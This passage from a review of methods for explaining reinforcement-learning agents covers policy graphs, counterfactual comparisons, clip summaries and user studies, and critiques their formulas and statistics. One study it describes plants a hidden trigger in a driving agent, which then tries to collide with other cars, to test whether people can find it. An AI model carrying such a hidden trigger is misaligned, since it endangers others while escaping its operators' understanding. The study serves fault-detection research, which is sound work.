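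They tested the method on a production task in which an agent makes an item that requires other items. One node contained all the states in which the agent held items 2 and 3. In those states, the agent always made item 1, which needs both, so a supervisor could check the node against the task's rules. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. However, these compact graphs needed a lot of data, with records covering half of all states in which the task was unfinished.

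Such nodes have no names, which makes a graph hard to read. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds labels, using fewer than 500 recorded steps and a list of descriptions from the user, such as "moving left slowly". A clustering tree groups the steps by state, action and value, and cutting the tree at different heights gives larger or smaller graphs. By default, *CAPS* picks the height that minimises the sum of the error in the nodes' values, the average uncertainty about the action within a node, and a penalty for each node. Each node's label includes the descriptions that apply to a large enough share of its states.

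In Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, the CAPS graph shows that the car varies its actions at the bottom of the valley, climbs high on the left slope, usually stops accelerating there, and then rolls down and up to the goal on the right.

McCalmon and colleagues showed online workers a picture of the car and asked which node it matched and what the agent would do next. Their abstract reports 80% correct on both questions with CAPS, compared with 10% for the next best graph, but these figures come from the twenty workers in each group who took longest. Among all workers, 70% were right with CAPS, 16% with an earlier kind of graph that used pictures, and 3% with the unlabelled graph of Topin and Veloso. The labels probably explain much of the difference, because workers who found the right CAPS node usually got the action right as well. Workers predicted only the next action,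 so the study doesn't show that people can use the graph to predict a long sequence of actions. An extended version, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), adds the time to reach the goal and the probability of failure to each node, which are closer to what an operator would ask about.

A graph also defines a policy, since one can look up the current node and choose an action with the probabilities given there. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) compare such a policy with the original agent on Cartpole. The graph's policy kept the pole up for the full 200 steps almost as often as the original agent (78.16% of attempts against 78.65%), but its cart movements did not closely match the agent's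 (a correlation of 0.26).

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph to answer questions about an agent's long-run behaviour. Someone proposes an outcome that the agent may be pursuing, and the method adds up the probabilities of all paths through the graph that lead to it. From one state in a cooking game, an agent had a 0.82 chance of delivering a soup. To explain how the agent would do this, the method lists the steps: picking up the soup, moving right, moving down and handing it over. At each step it follows the arrow to the node with the highest chance of success, so the list leaves out setbacks. A second version samples paths at random and sorts them into successes and failures.

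### When merging invents a future

All these graphs depend on which states share a node. An arrow with 50% probability may mean that the agent chooses at random, or that the node combines states in which the agent reliably takes different actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green and never on red or yellow. The light is green 5% of the time and red 45%. If a graph merges red and green into one node, it shows a 10% chance of going up, although the agent's action on green is certain.

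The error is worse over several steps. Suppose a room has a north door and a south door, and an agent always leaves by the door opposite the one it entered. Half of all visits begin at each door. If the whole room is one node, the graph has an arrow to each side, each with a probability of 50%. The graph therefore implies that an agent arriving from the north has a 50% chance of turning back, when the true probability is zero.

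Each arrow is correct as an average, because half of all visits end at the south door. Testing one-step predictions on randomly chosen visits would therefore reveal no error. The error appears only when one arrow into the room is combined with another out of it, as happens in every long forecast. With ten such rooms in a row, an agent entering the first from outside always comes out at the far end. According to the graph, it moves back and forth at random and has only a 1 in 11 chance of reaching the far end before coming back out where it started.

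Merging states into one node is safe if they all have the same probability of moving to each of the other nodes. The two kinds of visit to the room fail this condition, since one leads south with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. The delivery robot's three-state chain fails it too, because its "working" state combines full batteries with nearly empty ones.

Topin and Veloso's method avoids the simplest version of the room error because it never merges states with different actions. The error can still occur if the agent must first go east around a table, whichever door it came in by, and both exits are equally valuable. Every visit then begins with the same action, and the side of entry does not affect the value function, so the method never splits the node. In their production task, the graphs predicted later actions correctly when the environment had no randomness. With randomness,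 accuracy fell steadily as the horizon grew, which they attribute to averaging over merged states.

The remedy is to give the room two nodes, "entered from the north" and "entered from the south". Remembering more of the past multiplies the nodes and can soon make a graph unreadable, although Saulières notes that in some environments a small number of memory states can represent an agent's policy. To find which nodes need splitting, a developer can compare the graph with the original records over two steps. If the graph implies that half the agents will turn back but none in the records did, the node needs splitting. SSX is less prone to this error because it calculates its paths on the original states and groups them afterwards.

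### Where paths pass and what the agent aims for

A milestone shows that many of the agent's likely paths pass through a state, but not that the agent represents that state as a goal. In Four Rooms, an agent that moved at random would also have to use the doors to get from one room to another, so the doors would probably be milestones for it too. They reflect the walls at least as much as the policy. The preference for the door that leads to the goal's room does reflect the policy. Running SSX on a random policy as well would help separate the effects of the walls from those of the policy.

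Calling a forecast an intention does not close this gap. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous, but they define the strength of an intention as the probability that the agent brings the outcome about. From the working state, the delivery robot has an 80% chance of ever charging and a 100% chance of eventually being stranded. If someone proposed both outcomes as intentions, this definition would give the robot a stronger intention to be stranded than to charge. The probabilities are correct, but they measure how likely each outcome is, not what the robot is trying to do.

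Evidence about goals has to come from elsewhere, such as the internal plans that probes found in the Sokoban agent or the agent's behavior when the environment changes. If the operator closes the bridge and the robot takes the tunnel to the market instead, the bridge was only part of its route. If the robot waits at the barrier, the bridge might be a goal in itself, or the robot might never have learned another route.

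## Comparing the agent's course with an alternative

An operator who asks why the delivery robot is continuing its round usually has another course in mind, such as charging first. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) say in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* that people ask such questions naturally. Naming the alternative shortens the answer, which can leave out everything the two courses have in common. In the taxi example, someone might ask why the taxi refuels when it has 9 units of fuel instead of driving straight to the passenger.

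### Changing one action or the whole policy

The simplest comparison is to force one different action and then let the agent continue under its own policy. This shows what the operator would gain by overriding the robot once. Someone choosing between two versions of the robot's software instead needs to compare the two policies over the whole period.

Changing one action and changing the whole policy can have very different effects. Suppose the operator sends the three-state robot to the charger once, and it arrives without fail. It is back at work after two steps, and its chance of being stranded by step fifty falls from 61% to 59%. Suppose instead that a more careful policy halves the risk of being stranded on every working step, from 2% to 1%, and the robot keeps working when it would otherwise have been stranded. Its chance of being stranded by step fifty then falls from 61% to 37%.

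The single charge has so little effect partly because a full battery doesn't reduce the later risk in this model. But even in a realistic model, an agent following its policy often returns to its usual course after a single change. A small difference after one forced action therefore doesn't show that a lasting change would make little difference.

### Turning a question into an alternative policy

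Van der Waa and colleagues describe a method for turning a user's question into a comparison of two policies. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps and a monster, and moving through forest is penalised. The agent's state consists of coordinates and the contents of neighbouring squares, which would make a poor explanation. The researchers therefore propose training classifiers to translate states into concepts such as "next to a wall", and actions into outcomes such as "in a trap" or "at the goal". A developer chooses these concepts and outcomes in advance, so the answer can't include a consequence the developer didn't define, such as a blocked pavement.

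A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, when it could go right until it reaches a wall and then up. To build the alternative policy, the method adds two sets of values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The alternative policy uses values Q_f, which combine the agent's learned values, Q_t, with a second set, Q_I, that the method learns in simulation. Q_I gives a bonus to the actions in the user's question, and the agent then chooses its actions from Q_f in its usual way. The bonus has a weight of e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the starting state and the user can set σ. The weight falls to 37% at distance σ and to about 0.01% at 3σ, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's own.

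The agent may also depart from the requested course earlier if another action has a high enough expected reward. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage over forcing every action, because the result still reflects how the agent makes decisions. But the comparison may then differ from the one the user asked for, so the explanation should show which actions the alternative policy took.

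The formula for the bonus has a mistake. It multiplies the weight by the immediate reward of the requested action minus that of the agent's preferred action. If the requested action has the lower immediate reward, the result is a penalty, which discourages the course the user wants to see. Reversing the subtraction would not be enough, because two moves can have the same immediate reward and very different consequences later. On the grid, a step towards the monster's area and a step away from it give the same small negative reward. To work, the bonus must exceed the difference between the two actions' Q-values.

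The last stage simulates both policies for n steps, using a known or learned model of the environment, and translates each path into concepts and outcomes. The explanation includes only those that occur on one path and not on the other, which can hide differences in timing and amount. If both paths go through the forest, one for a single step and the other for ten, the explanation may leave out the forest.

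The basic version also follows the most likely transition at every step. For the delivery robot, this means uninterrupted work under both the original policy and the careful one, so the method would show no difference between them. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the possibility of building a Markov chain instead of a single path. The explanation could then give the probability of each outcome under each policy, which is what the operator needs. They left tests on realistic problems to later work, and their pilot survey only asked 82 people which example explanations they preferred.

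Later methods compare policies without starting from a question. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) searches for a policy that stays close to the agent's own but has gained or lost a skill. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two existing agents by showing how their courses diverge after states in which they choose different actions. The second method would suit a city deciding whether to permit a new version of the robot's software.

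### Showing two courses side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, a method that shows the result of one forced action as a video. In the experiments, the agent drives a green car on a busy motorway. At a chosen moment, a red rectangle separates from the car and shows where it would have gone if the agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy. Amitai and colleagues chose a length of seven steps as a compromise, because the two courses need time to diverge, but a longer video depends more on states that come after the choice.

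They first looked for moments with a large gap between the Q-values of different actions. These turned out to be moments when the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so the two courses looked almost the same. They then compared the states in which the two courses end. If the agent's own course leads to state p after k steps and the alternative leads to state q, the importance of the choice is

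|V(p) − V(q)|

where V is the agent's value function. This gives weight to what may happen after the video ends, but only as the agent estimates it. It also ignores rewards collected along the way. Suppose the alternative includes an extra lane change and a change back, and both courses end in the same state. The importance is then zero, although these agents earned a reward for every lane change.

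Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that one forced action is often easy to reverse, and propose that future work force a sequence of actions instead. Two nearly identical courses can still be useful to an operator, since they suggest that overriding the robot once would achieve little.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, change the agent's situation instead of its choice. A separate exploration policy steers the agent for a fixed number of steps to a state it rarely visits. The agent then continues under its own policy while people watch. In their experiment, the agent always started in one of four rooms during training, and ordinary rollouts never showed it in the room where the test began.

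This would help an operator who plans to move the delivery robot to a new depot. Starting the simulator in random states could produce impossible situations, whereas the exploration policy only reaches states that can occur in the training environment. But the videos don't show how often the agent would reach those states by itself. Frost and colleagues also used a hand-written exploration policy that could reach every part of a simple grid, and their results with users were mixed.

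### Scoring the actions in a recorded run

An operator with a recorded or simulated run of fifty steps may want to know which of the fifty actions made a difference. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, score each action by its effect on a condition that the user chooses, such as "the agent is at the goal". Let P(a) be the probability that the condition holds k steps ahead if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy. The score is

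P(a) − the average of P(a′) over all other available actions a′

The measure ranges from −1 to 1. It compares expected future outcomes and, unlike a difference in Q-values, works for events that carry no reward.

Because the score compares the robot's action with the average of the alternatives, an action can score well even when a better one was available. Suppose the robot takes a route with a 60% chance of an on-time delivery, and the other three routes have chances of 70%, 10% and 10%. The alternatives average 30%, so the robot's route scores 0.30. An operator with a particular alternative in mind should compare the robot's action with that one.

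Calculating the score is hard in the same sense as finding the worst scenario, so it becomes slow for long horizons unless the chain is small enough to list. Saulières and colleagues shorten the calculation by assuming that each of the last n of the k steps follows its most likely transition. If each action has three possible results, k = 10 and n = 5, the number of scenarios falls from 59,049 to 243, but the score leaves out small risks in those last five steps.

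*Backward explanation via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) avoids this approximation by working backwards through the run in short segments. The method finds the action in the last segment that contributed most to the condition. It then looks at the state in which the agent took that action and picks out a set of features that made success likely. Reaching a state with those features becomes the new condition for the preceding segment. For example, if Bob is no longer hungry because he ate, and he could eat because his fridge was full, the method next looks for the action that filled the fridge and finds that he went shopping.

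They applied this to a successful run on Frozen Lake, in a version where the agent moves in its chosen direction 60% of the time. Among the actions at steps 8 to 11, the one at step 11 contributed most to reaching the goal, with a score of 0.114. The action at step 9 then scored 0.102 for reaching a state like the one at step 11. It scored only 0.04 for reaching the goal, so a reader who overlooks the change of condition would overestimate its contribution to the goal. None of the actions at steps 5 to 8 scored above zero for the next condition. The method applies only to agents that always take the same action in the same state.

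### Picking out the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to summarise an agent's behaviour without making people watch hours of routine play. Their method measures the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and keeps clips around the states where the choice of action matters most. For a driver, a motorway exit is important because missing it can cause a long delay, while a turn in a city matters little if taking the next one leads to a similar arrival time. In an experiment with Ms Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS chose five clips of forty states each from fifty simulated games. Only ten of the forty states came after the important one, so each clip showed little of what the choice led to. A variant replaces a clip only with a more important one from a similar situation,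 so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical scenes, such as repeated escapes from a ghost.

Amir and Amir warn that the measure is sensitive to the number of available actions. One terrible option can make a state important, even if the agent would never take it. Suppose the delivery robot drives beside a canal, where its Q-values are 10 for continuing, 9.9 for slowing down and −50 for turning into the water. The importance is 60 at every step along the canal, although the robot is really choosing between two almost equal actions. *I Don't Think So* uses a version that compares the best action with the second best, which gives 0.1 here. Luss and colleagues add that an important state is not necessarily one the agent should aim for, so these clips don't replace milestones.

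*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the clips as representative of an agent's best performance. But Amir and Amir intended them to include failures too, and the formula gives successes no extra weight. The formula does rely on the agent's own Q-values, so a danger that those values don't reflect won't count as important. If the robot's Q-values don't reflect the chance that the market charger is occupied, the decision to drive there on a nearly empty battery may never appear in a summary.

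The clips also don't show how often anything happens, because HIGHLIGHTS selects extreme moments. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025).

### Ranking whole runs

In December 2025, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extended the measure from single states to complete runs. They multiply the importance of each state by a second term, which is meant to represent closeness to the goal. Of the terms they tried, the best was the state's value divided by the value of the goal state, ignoring the sign:

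I(s, a) = [max Q − min Q] × |V(s) / V(goal)|

A run's score is the average over all its steps. They ranked runs in two standard tasks. In LunarLander, an agent has to land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, it has to swing a jointed arm up to a target height in as few steps as possible. These are the averages for the five top-ranked runs:

| Task | Measure | Reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
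| LunarLander | max Q − min Q | 117 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander | multiplied by closeness to the goal | 207 | 319 |
| Acrobot | max Q − min Q | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| Acrobot | multiplied by closeness to the goal | −67.8 | 68.8 |

In LunarLander, the older measure selected five runs that all reached the time limit, while the new one selected successful landings. In Acrobot, the two differ by only 1.2 steps, based on averages of five runs with no spread reported. That difference is also unlikely to come from closeness to the goal. The agent loses a point at each step in Acrobot, so values are negative and approach zero near the goal. If the value estimates are accurate, ignoring the sign makes the second term largest when the agent is far from the goal.

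Clifford F and colleagues conclude that their measure is better at identifying optimal behaviour. The LunarLander results support this, but only in comparison with the other measure. Anyone with the recorded rewards could find the five runs with the highest average reward by sorting them, and the study doesn't compare the new measure with this method. The new measure also favours states from which the agent expects a high reward, so a high reward in the runs it selects is to be expected.

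The results are weak evidence of what a finished agent will tend to do. The candidates came from all of training, so some are runs by earlier versions of the agent with different policies. Even if they had all come from the finished agent, choosing the top five would show it at its best. The delivery robot lasts 54 steps on average before it is stranded, but the five longest of a hundred runs average about 210 steps, a length that only about one run in fifty reaches.

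The study then selects the best-performing of the top-ranked runs and tests whether the agent could have done better. At each state along this run, the method forces a different action and lets the agent continue. The alternatives all took longer in Acrobot and all earned less in LunarLander. Some alternatives to the older measure's top run did better than that run. Clifford F and colleagues take this as evidence that their method picks out optimal runs and explains why the agent took that path.

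A run selected for its outcome may owe part of its success to luck that the alternatives don't share. For example, the longest of a hundred runs of the delivery robot lasts about 280 steps. If we restart the robot from each step of that run with the same action as before, only chance can make a difference, yet about four in five of the restarted robots will be stranded sooner than the original. A reader who thought the restarts began with different actions would conclude that the robot had nearly always chosen well.

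How much this affects the published results depends on how random the two tasks and the agent's choice of actions were. If nothing was random, the alternatives show that no single change would have improved the run, given how the agent continues afterwards. The paper doesn't describe any step to match the randomness in the original run and the alternatives. If the original run came from an earlier version of the agent and the alternatives from the finished one, the comparison also mixes two policies.

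Clifford F and colleagues concede that their method is less useful for a fully trained agent, because most of its runs are of nearly the same quality. They suggest looking for a few critical states within a single run instead. The limitation affects most operators, who have a finished agent and want to know what it will do next.

### Matching or averaging chance

Comparing two courses requires separating the effect of the choice from the effect of luck. One trip to the charger makes the delivery robot 1.5 percentage points less likely to be stranded by step fifty. If the operator watches one independent run of each course, the runs end the same way about 52% of the time. The charging trip looks better in 25% of cases and worse in 23%, so watching a single pair of runs is almost as likely to mislead the operator as to help.

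Averaging over many rollouts solves this, but small effects need far more rollouts than large ones. The operator needs about 8,600 rollouts of each course for the difference to equal two standard errors. For the careful policy, which lowers the chance by 24 percentage points, about 35 of each are enough.

Matching is cheaper. The simulator gives both courses the same luck, such as the same traffic, the same weather and the same customers at home, so that most of the remaining difference comes from the choice. If X and Y are the results of the two courses, the variance of the difference is

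Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the same luck tends to help or harm both. In the charging example, suppose that after the trip the robot meets the same events as it would have met without it, only two steps later. Then the trip never causes a stranding by step fifty, and it prevents one in 1.5% of pairs. About 260 matched pairs now give the same precision as 8,600 independent rollouts of each course.

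Two runs that start with the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its random events, may still have different events. Once the robots take different actions, the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order, so a number that sets the traffic in one run may set the weather in the other. To prevent this, the developer has to tie each random number to an event, such as the traffic on a given street at a given time. COViz returns the simulator to the same saved state before each course, so everything matches up to the choice but not necessarily afterward.

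A single matched pair can be enough to answer a question about the past, such as whether a robot that broke down yesterday would have got home if it had charged first, provided the records show what the traffic would have done. Estimating what the robot will tend to do requires an average over many matched pairs, because nobody knows what traffic it will meet.

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, chooses which alternative to show partly by how certain it is to lead to its outcome. This avoids telling an operator that a different turn would have saved the robot when it would have done so only with luck. But if every alternative is uncertain, the operator still needs the probabilities of the outcomes under both the agent's course and the alternative.

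## What people learn from the explanations

An operator without a simulator may still have months of recordings of the delivery robot at work. Clips of what the robot did after similar moments suggest what it will do next, and viewers need no technical knowledge to watch them. But researchers often don't test whether viewers then understand the robot better. Towers reviewed 43 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and only 14 of them included a study with people.

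### Clips from similar moments

Towers proposes three ways of choosing which recordings to show. The simplest is the dataset similarity explanation, which uses a memory of past observations (in this case game screens) and the actions that the agent took. An encoder E turns each observation into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations have similar lists. For a new observation ô, the method finds the recorded observation oᵢ that minimises

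‖E(oᵢ) − E(ô)‖

and plays the n recorded steps that follow it. To produce another clip, it rules out everything within n steps of the first match and searches again. Towers used a memory of 60,000 steps and showed two clips of fifty steps, each lasting five seconds. The encoder works from the numbers inside the agent's own network, so two screens count as similar if the agent processes them in a similar way.

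Each clip is a real trajectory, so its events happened together and in that order. But it starts from a different state than the present one, and a small difference can change the agent's plan. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi went straight to its passenger, but with 9 it refuelled first. If the memory contained only taxis with 10 units, the clip for a taxi with 9 would leave out the refuelling. The search compares observations and ignores actions, so it would be sensible to look up the policy's action in the present state and reject any clip that begins with a different action. This would catch the misleading taxi clip if the fuel station and the passenger were in different directions.

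A clip of fixed length may also end before the agent finishes what it is doing. The skill explanation therefore divides the recordings into skills, which are repeated sequences of actions with a common purpose, and plays an example of the skill the agent seems to be using. The clip can begin before the matching moment and continues until the skill is complete. In practice, the automatic method found skills lasting from a few actions to several hundred, so Towers had to limit the length of the clips.

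Towers checks whether two examples of a skill are similar by aligning their actions. It adds a point for each match, subtracts one for each skipped action, and divides the best total by the length of the shorter example. This check is weak for very short skills, because a two-action example gets a perfect score against any longer one that contains the same two actions in a row.

The plan explanation adds a human-written sentence describing the skill. The explanation is based on a graph of the probabilities of moving from one skill to another, much like a policy graph. However, the method could not identify the next skill, so the videos described only the current one and did not show viewers a plan.

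### Clips that match a query

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose which recorded clips to see. A user picks from menus how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. On a simulated motorway, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind a car throughout. The system turns this request into a temporal logic formula, then searches forwards through the recording for the end of a matching stretch and backwards from there for its start. The search averaged 0.19 seconds over ten test queries.

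The researchers first let people type their requests freely. Requests about a frog crossing a road, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague for a search, so the researchers settled on menus. The motorway menus allow 30,000 queries, but an expert has to define the menu terms in advance. The options participants most often wanted but didn't have were specifying the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

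Searching by outcome can give a false impression of what an agent tends to do. A query for clips that go from lane 1 to lane 4 returns only those in which the car got there. One participant hoped such a query might show the car failing, and the experimenter had to explain that it couldn't. An operator who asks for clips that start at the market and end with a flat battery may likewise find several whether the risk is 1% or 60%. To estimate the risk, the operator would have to specify only the start and the number of steps, then work out what share of all the matching clips include a flat battery, but the interface shows only up to four matching clips at a time, chosen at random.

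### Predicted rewards in words

Towers also tried to explain predicted rewards in ordinary language. An agent retrained with Temporal Reward Decomposition predicts the reward at each future step separately, producing a list of forty numbers. A chart of these numbers means little to someone who does not know what an expected reward is, so Towers gave the numbers to GPT-4o, a large language model, with instructions to describe the pattern in one sentence and ignore values close to zero. Longer instructions also explained how the game awards points or included the current screen.

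The published examples show that these sentences need checking. In one Breakout position, the highest predicted reward was 0.27, which the instructions told the model to treat as a 27% chance of breaking a brick. But the model wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick in three steps, "with a high level of confidence". In one Space Invaders position, the model was given the same forty numbers with three versions of the instructions, and it predicted a hit in one step with one version, two steps with another and three with the other.

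Summaries can also leave out the later part of the forecast. For one Ms Pac-Man position, the language model listed nine moments at which the agent would probably eat a dot, the last at step 34. When Towers added the screen to the instructions, the model mentioned only the two at steps 2 and 5. A program that inserts the numbers into a fixed sentence would avoid such errors, but Towers preferred a language model because it adapts more easily to new environments.

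### What people prefer

In a first survey, Towers asked 26 university students to rate the three kinds of clip and two kinds of saliency map, using examples from Breakout, Space Invaders and the submarine game Seaquest. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements, including that the explanation had enough detail and that they could use it to predict the agent's next action. Plan clips averaged 4.0, similarity clips 3.5 and skill clips 3.3, while the saliency maps averaged 2.5.

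The students also compared explanations in pairs and preferred clips to saliency maps 83% of the time on average. However, the percentages reported for individual pairs are all multiples of one sixth, such as 17%, 50% and 67%. Twenty-six answers could not produce 17% or 67%, so each comparison may rest on as few as six answers.

Plan clips differ from skill clips only in the written description, so the description probably accounts for most of the gap between 3.3 and 4.0. The survey couldn't show whether the description made the students' understanding more accurate, because no question had a right answer. Students rated how well they thought they could predict the agent's next action, but they weren't asked to predict it. The pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues had the same limitation.

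### Recognising what an agent is after

Towers's second study, from 2025, used questions with right and wrong answers. It was based on Ms Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. After eating an energy pill, she can also eat the ghosts for a while. Towers trained four agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible.

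A hundred people saw game screens with explanations of what one of these agents was doing, and chose which of the four goals it had. Each of the twenty screens could appear with any of the four agents, so people could not tell the goal from the screen alone. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, for a total of 1,600 answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Goals recognised, if the rest were guesses |
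|---|---|---|
| Clips from similar moments | 53.0% | 37% |
| Summary of predicted rewards | 34.9% | 13% |
| Name of the next action | 28.7% | 5% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | none |

Random guessing would give 25% correct answers. The right-hand column assumes that people either recognised the goal or guessed evenly among the four options. For pure guessing, 400 answers have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so people clearly did better than chance with the clips and the reward summaries. The other two results are compatible with guessing. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each person gave several answers.

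The clips may have done best because they show more of the future. A five-second clip covers fifty steps, whereas the name of the next action covers one. The reward summaries failed even though the agents' rewards differ greatly. The surviving agent earns 0.5 at every step, and the agent trying to lose a life loses 0.5 at every step. The dot-eater earns 1 every two or three steps, while the agent after pills and ghosts earns 1 every twenty to thirty. Someone with accurate predictions and a list of these rules could easily tell the agents apart. Most of the useful information was therefore lost in the predictions, in the sentences, or in people's attempts to connect the sentences with a goal.

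Some goals should also be harder to recognise than others. The dot-eater has to avoid ghosts, and an agent trying to survive will eat the dots in its path, so the two can look alike. In fifty steps the dot-eater collects around twenty dots, while the agent after pills and ghosts earns only about two rewards, so a clip may show little more than that agent approaching a pill or ghost. An agent that runs into ghosts seems easy to identify except while the ghosts are edible, when it keeps away from them and resembles an agent trying to survive.

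People were poor at judging whether their own answers were right. Towers found that accuracy correlated only weakly with people's confidence, how well they felt they understood the explanation, and how easy they found the task. A person's average confidence had almost no relation to how many answers they got right. Towers also reviews a 2023 study by Huber and colleagues, in which average scores for identifying what mattered to an agent ranged from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3, depending on the explanation, while satisfaction did not differ significantly. An operator who feels sure of a robot's purpose after watching a clip therefore has little reason to rely on that feeling.

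SARFA, the saliency method in the Ms Pac-Man study, had previously helped people solve chess puzzles. Towers describes a 2020 experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles when SARFA highlighted the important pieces, 57% when nothing was highlighted, and 25% with another saliency method. Highlighted pieces can help a player find a good move without revealing a program's goal, so an explanation's success on one task is poor evidence that it will help with another.

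Luss and colleagues presented their study of milestones as a test of whether people could predict the policy's behaviour, but it also tested whether they could recognise its goal. They analysed 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, after removing five probable duplicates. Each participant saw ten SSX explanations and ten from VIPER, a method that produces decision rules, shown here as pictures of the board. For each explanation, participants chose "eating food", "hunting the ghost" or "unclear" to describe what the policy was doing.

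People answered correctly more often with SSX's milestones than with VIPER's explanations (p = 0.01). If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. People marked fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the VIPER ones. Someone guessing between the two goals would be right half the time, so if the researchers counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, part of the difference may reflect how willing people were to guess.

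### Predicting the next action

A person can recognise an agent's goal and still not know what it will do at the next junction. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked online workers to predict a single move by a player called Bob in a maze. The workers first memorised the simple rule of another player, Alice. They then read a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer. The tree came in two versions. The complete tree always ended in Bob's move, while the contrastive tree gave his move only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise ended in "same as Alice".

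The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 workers for failing practice questions, so the results apply only to people who are fairly comfortable with such charts. When the contrastive tree was large (nine or ten possible endings), workers answered faster with the complete tree. When the contrastive tree was small (four or five endings), workers' speed did not differ significantly between the two types, even when the complete tree was about twice the size. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% without significant differences, and the contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure.

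Almost all the workers remembered Alice's rule when asked. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may have been keeping it in mind while reading the tree. If so, explaining a new version of the robot's software only by how it differs from the old one could take more effort to follow than a full description, unless the list of differences is much shorter. The result gives little evidence about telling an operator what would happen if the robot charged first, because these trees compared rules rather than consequences.

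Bob's rules were randomly generated, and the trees reproduced them in more than 99% of cases. The experiment therefore tested how well people read an accurate explanation, which is the best case. If errors were independent, even someone who was 90% accurate on each move would get ten moves in a row right only 35% of the time when tracing Bob's path.

### Finding a fault

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without technical training could use their query system. Forty online participants matched queries with videos and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. The 38 participants whose answers were analysed did better than chance on all six questions, and on four of the questions about 90% of their answers were correct. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing the car's position relative to other cars, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding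 the condition on what happens during the clip. This shows that people can learn the query language, but it doesn't show that using it helps them understand the agent better.

The second study was closer to a developer's work. A car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car beside it (just below it on the screen), then began trying to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used the query system, and five watched up to forty clips that HIGHLIGHTS had chosen as important. Students received 3 points for the exact trigger and 1 for a partly correct answer.

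| | Queries (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after two sample videos | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after using the system | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in the final answer | 4 | 1 |

The groups are too small for a statistical comparison, and the HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses. The scoring may also explain part of that group's decline. In the early round, students could list several possible triggers and received 2 points if the correct one was among them. In the final round they had to choose one, so a student undecided between a correct and a partly correct answer could drop from 2 points to 1 without having learned anything false.

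How the students worked is better evidence than their scores. In a warm-up task with another faulty agent and four possible triggers, all eight students with the query system could test the options one by one until they found the right one. The HIGHLIGHTS group had to wait for a relevant clip, and mostly chose the option they had seen most often. One of them said even a hundred more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they needed a way to prove an idea wrong. An operator who suspects that the robot runs flat only on wet days also needs a way to test that idea, and can look for a wet day when it didn't.

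### Predicting how things will end

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a long-range forecast. Its 270 participants, who were students and online workers, saw explanations of an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One group saw the agent's expected future reward and risk in particular states, another saw a CAPS policy graph, and a third saw the same kind of graph with the reward and risk figures added. All participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a dangerous state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

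The main results average these three questions. For agents without protection against interference, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the figures alone and 60% with either graph. For protected agents, they answered correctly 69% of the time with the figures, 74% with the plain graph and 77% with the combined one. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation was the most effective. But each average appears to come from about 270 answers, so its 3.7-point lead over the plain graph is only about one standard error of the difference. The evidence that a graph works better than isolated figures is stronger, at least for unprotected agents.

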